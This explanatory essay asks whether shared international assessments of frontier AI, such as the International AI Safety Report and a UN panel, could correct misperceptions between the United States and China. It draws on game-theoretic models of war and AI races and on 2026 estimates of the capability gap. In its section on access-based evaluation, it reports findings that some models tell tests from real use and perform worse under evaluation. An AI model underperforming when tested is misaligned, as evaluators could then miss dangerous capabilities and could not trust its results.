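# Shared International Assessments of Frontier AI Progress as a Remedy for Misperception Between Rival States

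## What is a shared international assessment of AI progress, and what is it for?

A shared international assessment of AI progress is a report in which experts from many countries describe what the most advanced AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving. Two exist. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The other is a preliminary report that a United Nations scientific panel issued a few months later. Governments started these projects mainly to learn about the technology and its dangers, but they might also be useful between rivals. Companies in the United States and China build systems that the other country's government cannot inspect, so either government could overrate its rival's progress and race to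 catch up or, in the worst case, attack. An assessment that both governments trusted might correct that mistake.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, whether or not they have been released. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, such as writing software and answering chemistry questions, unlike a narrow system that only plays chess. Bengio and colleagues define the term in nearly the same way, as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". The definition needs to include unreleased systems because part of the frontier is hidden from the public. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have systems in-house that are more capable than anything the public can use.

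Political scientists have long studied misperception as a cause of war. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) used the word broadly to cover faulty inferences, miscalculations of what an act will lead to, and misjudgments of how others will respond to one's policies. He thought wars and misperceptions were both too varied for a definitive conclusion about how misperception affects war. An assessment of AI addresses a narrower problem, a government's mistaken beliefs about a rival's capabilities or intentions, and it addresses capabilities much more than intentions. Test scores can show officials in Washington that a Chinese model is weaker than they had feared, but not what Beijing intends to do with it.

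A hidden breakthrough is a large advance in AI capability that a state or company has made but not disclosed. Such breakthroughs are difficult for any assessment to handle because a government can fear one whether or not it exists, and would expect to find no sign of it in the published record either way.

A common assessment is a single account of AI capabilities and trends that rival governments both treat as a sound basis for decisions. Whether an assessment is common depends on who relies on it, regardless of who wrote it. Even an excellent report with contributors from every continent would not give Washington and Beijing a common assessment if either government did not read it.

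### Three forms of assessment

The simplest form is the literature synthesis, in which experts compile an assessment from published evidence without testing any systems themselves. One example is the Safety Report, whose 2026 edition had more than 100 contributing experts and covers evidence published before December 2025. Experts writing a synthesis need nobody's permission, can cover the whole field, and can record where specialists disagree, but they can use only what companies, academics and governments have chosen to publish. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) lists this among the limitations of the Safety Report's interim version, whose writers had no mechanism for taking in classified or proprietary data. The restriction matters more in AI than in fields such as climate science, because companies own much of the most current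 evidence on AI.

An observatory is a standing body that continuously collects and publishes comparable data. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy states that does not include China, runs one that concentrates on national AI policies and trends. In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed a more ambitious one. It would keep a worldwide database of AI incidents in a standard format, a register of the systems with the largest social and economic effects, and pooled figures on spending, location and use. Its staff could notice a trend changing between annual reports, if the change shows up in something they can count, but they would still depend on the information others provide. Mulgan and colleagues complained that developers deliberately keep much of the most important work secret,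 so they also wanted the observatory to set rules on access to models and encourage whistleblowers, which would take it beyond collecting and publishing data.

Access-based evaluation lets outsiders test a developer's systems, including unreleased ones, or inspect its records. The nearest thing to a working example is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading developers' models, some of them before release. Its staff can see part of what a synthesis must leave out, but they see only the systems a developer shows them, and testing can mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

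Intrusive monitoring is also politically difficult. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe monitoring that ranges from states reporting on their own compliance to foreign inspectors visiting large data centres, roughly as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. They expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive. If they are right, as seems very likely, states will be least willing to let their rivals collect the evidence those rivals most want.

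The three forms can supply evidence to one another. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the testing institutes, could receive confidential data from companies, remove or aggregate anything sensitive, and pass the rest to the scientists who write public reports. A synthesis would then rest partly on evidence its writers had not seen in its original form. That may be good enough for a ministry in a friendly country, but a suspicious rival would also have to trust the intermediary.

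### Three aims

People who call for an international assessment of AI usually have one of three purposes in mind, but they often write as if any such assessment would serve all three.

One purpose of a shared assessment is to inform governments that lack expertise. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments had too little detailed, timely information about AI to govern it well, and proposed that states measure and monitor the technology themselves. The Safety Report grew out of a similar worry. Stephen Clare, one of its lead writers, told a seminar in Washington that governments had faced many questions about AI with little consensus on the technical facts (Xu 2026, *Experts examine AI's potential risks*). Member states included this aim in the UN panel's founding document, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025),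 where they stressed that the panel's work should help countries build their own capacity in AI.

Another purpose is to agree on risks. Pouget and colleagues argue that a shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though they add that it does not guarantee progress. The hope is that governments that accept the same description of an AI danger will find it easier to act against it together.

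The third aim, unlike the other two, is to correct rival governments' estimates of each other. Two governments may agree that AI could help a novice make a biological weapon and still hold very different beliefs about whose laboratories are ahead.

An international body can therefore inform governments well and still fail to correct rivals' misperceptions of each other. Suppose American officials already know how good the best public Chinese model is, but believe China has a secret model that is a year ahead of it. An international panel then publishes a flawless study of every public model. A ministry with no AI specialists would learn a lot from the study, but the American officials would learn almost nothing, because it has no evidence about whether China is hiding a better model. If the study shows that the public model is stronger than they thought, they may well raise their estimate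 of the secret one to match.

Ho and colleagues reached a similar judgement. They compared eight possible functions of an international body with four objectives it might serve. They gave building consensus on opportunities and risks a "yes" for spreading beneficial technology and for safe development, but a "no" for managing geopolitical risk. The functions they gave a "yes" for that objective were monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing power. These ratings are the considered opinion of eleven authors, including Bengio, who later chaired the Safety Report, not experimental results. Their geopolitical category is also broader than misperception, since it includes states that understand each other perfectly well but neglect regulation to stay competitive.

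Mulgan and colleagues were more hopeful, and thought that standardised incident reports could lower the odds of miscommunication in an AI arms race. That seems plausible for accidents, because when a system's failure in one country affects another, a common record may keep the affected government from mistaking it for an attack. An incident database does much less to prevent miscommunication about systems that have never left the laboratory.

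Governments can also be wrong about public facts, and a synthesis or an observatory could help correct those errors. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, the UN panel's preliminary report puts 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers in the United States and 15 per cent in China. An official who thought the two countries were level could correct that belief without inspecting anything. However, the UN panel has a further limitation for the third of these purposes, because the UN General Assembly confined it to the non-military domain and much of what a government fears is what a rival's armed forces might do with AI.

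### Who would have to accept it, and how far

Four kinds of actor matter most:

- The US government is one of the two rivals whose estimates are in question, and most of the computing power that the UN panel counted lies on its territory.
- The Chinese government is the other. Companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to UN News.
- Private developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, hold most of the evidence. They know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how their models did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed.
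- National AI testing institutes, which many governments call AI safety institutes, employ technical staff to examine advanced models. In August 2024 Pouget and colleagues counted ten countries and the European Union that had committed to founding one. They described the group as geopolitically friendly, and whether China would join it was then an open question.

Governments can accept an assessment to different degrees, and weak acceptance is easily mistaken for strong. The weakest form is taking part, which means nominating experts, supplying data or commenting on drafts. China took part in the 2026 Safety Report in this sense, as it is listed among the countries represented on the report's advisory panel. The United States is not listed, yet researchers at Stanford and MIT helped write the report, so whether a country's scientists took part is a poor guide to whether its government did.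 Taking part also commits a state to little. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and under its disclaimer the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

Endorsing a report means backing it in public. A government can back the creation of a report without endorsing its findings. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which led to the Safety Report, and the United Nations records that the General Assembly set up its AI panel by consensus in August 2025. In both cases, states backed the project before any report was written.

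Citing a report's findings in public statements takes little commitment, because one can choose which findings to cite. Xu's article in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, repeated the Safety Report's warning that nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download) after release. It also repeated the findings that China had produced 24.2 per cent of the notable models of 2024 and that Chinese open models had narrowed the gap with the leading closed ones. The article did not come from a ministry, and the findings it cited don't show that any official in Beijing has changed their view of American progress.

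Relying on a report means letting it change one's own estimates and decisions. A shared assessment might lead an intelligence service to lower its forecast of a rival's progress, or a government to drop a crash programme. Outsiders will seldom see this happen. The degrees also don't build on one another, since a government may quietly rely on a report that it declines to endorse, perhaps because it dislikes the institution behind it, or endorse one that its analysts ignore.

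A shared assessment could correct a government's misperception only if the government relied on it, and even reliance on both sides may not be enough. The economist Thomas Schelling described a reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each side is tempted to strike first because it fears that the other is so tempted. A government in that position needs a sound estimate of its rival and some reason to think that its rival has a sound estimate of it. Correcting a misperception can also give a government a reason to hurry, if it learns from a source it trusts that its rival really is ahead.

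The two questions to answer are whether rival governments, above all the United States and China, would rely on a common assessment of AI, and whether it would calm them if they did.

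## How can misjudging a rival's AI progress lead to a race or an attack?

A government that overrates its rival's AI progress may speed up its own work and spend less on testing and safeguards than it would otherwise think wise, or it may try to stop the rival by sabotage or force. Economists and political scientists worked out most of the reasoning behind both reactions long before governments worried about AI, usually with armies or nuclear weapons in mind. Their models partly support the hope that better information would help, but in several of them accurate information makes matters worse.

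### Fear of the other side's fear

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he guesses that the burglar expects it. Schelling thought two nuclear powers could be in the same position. Each might be only slightly tempted to strike first, not enough to start a war, but the temptation could grow as each thought about what the other feared.

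A game with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Two governments must each choose to wait or strike. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, and its rival faces the same values.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Government waits | 10 | −20 |
| Government strikes | 6 | −5 |

Peace is the best result for both, so a government would wait if it were certain that its rival would too. If the rival will strike with probability p, waiting is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, and striking is worth 6(1 − p) − 5p, or 6 − 11p. Waiting is better only if p is below 4/19, about 21 per cent.

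Suppose the government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival wants war whatever happens. That is well below the level at which striking becomes the better choice, so it waits. Now suppose it also thinks that a peaceful rival may be afraid, and that such a rival has a 15 per cent chance of striking in self-defence. The total chance of being struck is 10 per cent plus 15 per cent of the remaining 90, or 23.5 per cent. Waiting is then worth about 2.9 and striking about 3.4. The government does better to attack, even though it wants peace and its rival very probably does too, so a rival that can follow this reasoning is right to be afraid.

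A misjudgement of AI progress could raise either percentage. Officials who believe their rival is months away from a system that could disable their defences may think the rival is more likely to attack. They may also suspect that the rival expects them to act before the system is ready.

Schelling then tested his intuition, and his first model contradicted it. He gave each player a fixed probability of attacking without good reason, whether from irrationality, a mistake or a secret preference for war, and assumed that both players knew both probabilities. In this model, fear of the other's fear did not raise the risk of attack. If both probabilities were low enough, each player could see that the other had no need to strike in self-defence, and neither chose to. If either was too high, both attacked. In the game above, two governments that know the probability is 10 per cent on each side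 will both choose to wait, and the risk of attack from each will stay at 10 per cent.

The spiral appeared only when he changed the model. In one version, nervous players become more likely to shoot as they see each other growing more frightened. In another, they calculate carefully but rely on an imperfect warning system, which can miss a real attack or mistake seagulls for bombers. For a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will act on weaker evidence, and so is more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival has to allow for that, and may lower its own standard of evidence. Depending on the values used in the model, these adjustments either settle or keep growing. Even if they settle, both sides would be safer if they had agreed to require stronger evidence before attacking.

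Scholars dispute how much of this applies to calm, calculating governments. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) cites the political scientist Robert Powell, who argued that no such spiral exists between rational adversaries. Fearon thought that if two states both preferred peace and their only problem was coordination, they could solve it by talking. On either view, the spiral needs some hidden fact or source of error to continue, and an assessment might remove one. Schelling's reassuring result requires both sides to know the basic probabilities of attack, and to know that the other side knows them. A report on AI could correct one of the beliefs governments use to estimate those probabilities, though it can't supply the probabilities themselves.

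Schelling also gave a selfish reason for informing a rival. A country that plans no surprise attack benefits if its enemy can see this, because an enemy that doesn't expect an attack has less reason to launch one. He suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other side's warning system. But he thought some improvements would not help, because they would lead governments to tolerate more false alarms.

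### What each side keeps to itself

Fearon asked why rational states fight. War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there should be a bargain that both prefer to war. In his example, two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If they agree that each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and any split that leaves both with more than $30 is better than fighting. But if each is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

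Two overconfident states could, in principle, correct their estimates by comparing what they know. According to Fearon, they often fail to because each has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide its strength so that an attack comes as a surprise.

His main example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better information, because its intelligence service had studied Russia's forces in the region and it knew how much its own army had improved. Most historians who have examined the case think Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to, so Japan stood to gain by convincing the Russians of its strength. But the Russians had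 no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it expected to win, it would have made its victory less likely.

A state with a strong AI programme would face the same two difficulties as Japan. Its rival might not believe its claims, and proving them could reveal a new training method that is valuable because nobody else has it. An international panel could help with the first difficulty, since a rival might believe independent experts when it would not believe a ministry. It could do little about the second, because the state would have good reason to keep the panel away from the method.

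Fearon was also unsure how often secrets about military strength cause wars. If they often did, leaders in a crisis should sometimes take a rival's firmness as a sign that it is stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this, although leaders often changed their minds about a rival's willingness to fight. He suggested that leaders may disagree about relative power more because the question is complicated than because the other side has secrets. If so, a literature synthesis would have better prospects.

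A second cause of war in Fearon's account is harder for an assessment to address. Two states may judge everything correctly and still fight because one of them can't make a believable promise. Suppose they dispute something worth 10 over all future years, of which 1 comes in the first year, and a war would cost the weaker state 1. This state has a 50% chance of winning a war now but will have only a 10% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 4 to it (half of 10, minus 1). If it waits, the most its rival can give it is the whole of the first year's benefit, worth 1. From the second year its threat to fight is worth nothing (one-tenth of 10, minus 1), so the rival can keep everything. The rival would promise better terms to avoid a war, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it had grown stronger, so the weaker state attacks now.

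Fearon called this a commitment problem, and stressed that it arises partly because the two sides agree about relative power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of his causes, private information and commitment problems, to the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. It concludes that both contribute to a significant risk of war, and that commitment problems contribute more.

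A trustworthy forecast could make a commitment problem worse. Standard models assume that states know how power will shift. The model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, where states have to estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, still produces wars, but fewer than the standard models do. A government that isn't sure it is about to fall behind has less reason to start a war to prevent it, so a respected panel that removed that doubt could make the government more likely to attack.

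### Attacks on programmes that may not exist

A government may also attack because it suspects a programme it can't see. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) studied power shifts caused by a state's military investment, which they consider more common than shifts from ordinary economic growth. If other states can see the investment perfectly, the result is peace, because the investing state knows that its rival would attack before the programme was complete and so doesn't start it. But a state that can hide the investment may be tempted to finish the work in secret and confront its rival with the result. The rival can foresee this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

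A state with no programme can still be attacked, because it looks much the same from outside as a state that hides one well. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over suspected weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors later found no stockpiles.

Debs and Monteiro's model makes a better case for transparency than Fearon's example of the declining state, because in their model the rising state can choose to stop. If its power depends on a deliberate investment, a rival that can see the investment can deter it with a threat. Transparency about a shift that is coming anyway only tells the declining state how long it has left. AI fits neither model neatly. Companies invest deliberately, and a government could order them to stop, but they are also competing for customers, and neither the United States nor China could easily give up the economic benefits. Some of the investment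 is also much easier to see than the rest. A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites, while an improved training method may exist only in the files of a few dozen researchers.

### Threats to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI, apply similar reasoning to AI. They expect states to treat a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival whether it succeeds or fails. The rival could use such a system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, itself included. Other states would therefore disable the project before it finished, and since every state can foresee this, none should attempt one.

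*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the leading AI powers already deter one another from seeking AI dominance through the threat of sabotage. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. In its example, escalation starts with espionage and moves through covert tampering with training runs to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then to physical strikes and wider hostilities. The paper considers physical strikes probably unnecessary, but notes that governments have considered preventive attacks before, as the United States did in the early 1960s when China was developing a nuclear bomb.

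On this account, a project is in danger as soon as any rival believes, rightly or wrongly, that it poses an unacceptable risk. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that rumours alone can cause fear. They want states to agree on what they will tolerate and to separate projects that threaten others from ordinary commercial services. They argue that the threat of sabotage would also help, because a state could use it to demand inspections. They also imagine an AI inspector that examines a site's code and reports only whether the site is building a forbidden system, though they admit this is speculative.

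Critics doubt that mutual deterrence through the threat of sabotage would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability would depend on whether each side could see enough of the other's projects and had enough ability to sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow both sides, but warns that sabotage could escalate into military conflict. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

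The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it looks. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a bid for dominance has to be inferred from what a company or ministry is doing with its computers, and two competent intelligence services could look at the same data centre and disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. For the same reason, a government whose training run fails by accident may conclude that its rival sabotaged it, and retaliate.

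A shared assessment could reduce errors of this kind if it gave both governments the same account of what a project can do. It would need to leave out some details, because a report that revealed where a programme keeps its main computers, or which part of its work is furthest ahead, might reassure a rival but also help it choose what to attack. Saboteurs also need to know what to target, which is why espionage is the lowest rung of the escalation ladder.

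### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

A race can end badly even if nobody attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. If that is right, governments that overrate a rival's progress may take that risk needlessly. But the best-known model of an AI race suggests that accurate information could also make competitors less careful.

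In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some ceiling, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that harms everyone, so if the winner chose 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

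The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team would hate to see a rival win safely. It ranges from none, where a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, to complete, where the team considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compared what happens when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows everyone's. They found that more information increased the danger, as did more teams and more enmity.

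The reason is clearest with two teams, complete enmity and full information. The weaker team loses nothing by abandoning safety, because it regards defeat as no better than disaster. The stronger team must therefore be able to beat a rival that takes no precautions, so its safety level can be no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

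The table below shows the average chance of disaster for two teams under the same rules, calculated from the model for three illustrative cases.

| Capability ceiling | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Complete | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | Complete | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | Half | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row of the table, but real governments have at least a rough idea of what their own companies can do. An international assessment would move them from knowing only their own position to knowing both. That change raises the risk in the top row, where capability matters a great deal, and has no effect in the middle row. It lowers the risk in the bottom row, where a rival's safe victory is worth half as much as one's own.

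Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examined the same trade-off between safety and speed in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They also varied what competitors know about each other's capabilities, and found that disclosure can reduce the danger in some races and increase it in others. The two-team example suggests one reason. A team that learns it has a wide lead can be careful without falling behind, whereas learning that the lead is narrow gives both teams reason to cut corners on safety.

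The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also leaves out misperception. Its teams may lack information, but they are never wrong about the odds. Suppose a leader is ahead by 0.6 but believes it is ahead by only 0.2. If enmity is complete, it will choose a safety level of 0.2 and run an 80 per cent risk of disaster, when it could have won with a risk of 40 per cent. Correcting the mistake would halve the risk. But a leader that overestimates its lead would take fewer precautions if it learned the truth.

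The model is too simple for these percentages to be forecasts. It assumes a single winner and leaves out negotiation, regulation and attacks on a rival. Real companies also have other reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits and the loss of customers. But the effect of a narrow lead doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A government would plausibly find it harder to delay a launch for safety tests if it knew that its rival was a month behind.

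### What has transparency done in practice?

Dan Lindley looked for evidence outside the models in *Promoting Peace with Information* (2007). He studied the Concert of Europe, through which the great powers managed crises after the defeat of Napoleon, and United Nations peacekeeping missions in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia. Transparency helped, but less reliably than its advocates often assume. The Concert's regular meetings helped governments learn what the others wanted, but also helped them make threats and bargain harder.

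Information was most useful in peacekeeping missions where people had little of it and rumours were spreading. In Namibia and Cambodia, the UN could use broadcasts and other public information to counter false stories and explain what was going to happen. On the Golan Heights, Israel and Syria already watched each other closely, so the UN had less to add.

The United States and China are more like Israel and Syria than Cambodian voters in this respect, because both have large intelligence services and many specialists who read the other country's research. A public report could still settle arguments inside a government or contradict a rumour that has reached politicians. Peacekeepers also had an easier job in one way, because they could count soldiers and tanks in the open.

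### Two governments reading the same report

Whether accurate information calms a government depends first on what the government wants. Information can prevent an attack made out of fear, but it does little to restrain a government that prefers victory to peace. In the worked game, suppose a government learns from a report that its rival is less frightened than it had believed, and lowers its estimate of the chance that the rival will strike in self-defence from 15 per cent to 5. The total chance of the rival attacking is then 14.5 per cent, and the government goes back to waiting. But if a successful first strike were worth 12 to the government instead of 6, striking would be better whatever the rival was likely to do, so no report about the rival could make waiting the better choice.

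Whether a report helps also depends on how advanced the rivals actually are. It helps when the rival is weaker than the government believed, and it can do the most good when both sides have overrated each other. If the rival really is about to pull away, the report confirms the government's fear. The report also matters most in that case, because a government that distrusts its own analysts may believe an international panel.

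A common assessment also poses a difficulty because both governments read it. If a report put the United States well ahead and projected that the gap would widen, officials in Washington who had feared that China had drawn level could slow down and test more carefully. But officials in Beijing would learn, from a source they trust, that their position will be worse next year, like that of the declining state in Fearon's example. If the report instead found the two countries level, neither would have much reason to fear imminent domination, but both would know that a small shortcut could decide the race.

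A finding that reduces the danger of attack can therefore increase the danger of a careless race, and vice versa. The best case is a wide lead that the weaker side accepts, perhaps because it expects a share of the benefits and has some assurance that the leader won't use its advantage to dictate terms. The leader could then take its time, and the weaker side would have less reason to attack or to abandon its own precautions. A scientific panel can report how wide the lead is, but the assurance has to come from the governments.

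## How far apart are the United States and China, and how well can anyone tell?

Most tests that outsiders published in 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. These estimates cover only the models that testers could access, and they change with the choice of test. They also haven't prevented alarm. Twice since the start of 2025, a single model has convinced officials or investors that they had misjudged what a rival could build.

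### Two alarms

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. R1's release wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Many people believed that China had caught up, and for less than $6 million, a tiny fraction of what American companies were spending.

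Neither belief was right. The $6 million figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek stated there that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost that the existing trend of falling prices would predict. Amodei runs a competitor and was defending export controls on chips, but later scores support his main point. On an index that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles from many tests, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have never trailed by less than four months.

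Most of the evidence needed to correct the error was public before the panic began. DeepSeek published its V3 report in December 2024, and anyone could download R1 and test it. Experts writing a literature synthesis could have explained the cost figure within days from public sources.

The alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 was different because the model was a large advance. Anthropic warned the Trump administration about it, and people in industry and government regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, published in the Los Angeles Times in May, reported that the model had alarmed both governments enough for officials to explore reviving talks on an emergency channel. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the paper that many Chinese technologists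 were impressed "to the point of despair".

Government testers confirmed much of this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. AISI's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used a test called ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent of the available points and GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was probably the strongest open-weight model in the world when it came out in June, scored 21 per cent.

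The same results also show that some of the alarm was excessive. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 70.5 per cent to 65.6 on CAISI's other main hacking test, a set of 285 security puzzles, so Mythos Preview was not uniquely capable. AISI also points out that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that models face no penalty for setting off alerts, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded bank or ministry.

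American officials could check the claims about Mythos because CAISI tested a non-public version with its outer safeguards switched off. Testers in Beijing presumably had no such version, so Chinese officials had to rely on Anthropic's account and whatever Western institutes chose to publish. A synthesis would have been enough to correct the DeepSeek error, but only access-based evaluation could show how credible the claims about Mythos were.

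### What the estimates compare

AISI and CAISI run tests themselves, while Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single score. Epoch AI's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson compared open-weight and closed models in May 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The table shows these and the three organisations' other estimates.

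| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on short hacking tasks | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on a long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
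| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on hacking alone | 4 months |

The four-month figure for open-weight models is only a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China, because it doesn't compare countries. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, but Google and OpenAI have also released open-weight models, and Alibaba has kept the weights of some of its own private. The figure would leave out a closed Chinese model that was better than all the open-weight ones.

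A lag in months also depends on how one counts. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and the model scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind counting from GPT-5, which it had passed, or five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not yet reached. The blogger scaling01 describes this problem in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers to draw a smooth trend line through each side's models and measure the distance between the lines. CAISI also draws such trend lines.

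Edwards and Emberson used a more generous rule. Because each score is uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from resampled test results. They counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When they instead required its main score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

CAISI borrows its method from school examinations. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

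p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability by finding the values that best fit the results, with equal weight for cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task where V4 has an even chance. V4's performance was close to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

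A government that cared mainly about hacking or mainly about science could reasonably replace the equal weights with others. Counting only hacking cuts CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 from six months to four.

Estimates of DeepSeek V4's lag behind American models range from two months to eight. CAISI noted that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. DeepSeek's own technical paper gave a longer lag of roughly three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. AISI's estimate of five months for short hacking tasks falls inside that range. So a leading Chinese developer and the US government agree that China's best model was behind, and differ by a few months on how far.

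Sources agree less about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI found that open-weight models trailed by 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a gap that had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months according to outside data. But Edwards and Emberson's estimate of four months was slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found for 2023 to October 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, thought the national gap might be widening, because American companies now use AI to develop their next models faster.

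News reports make the disagreement look larger. In October 2026, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that Chinese models trailed by 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. Four days later, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of around 3 per cent the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

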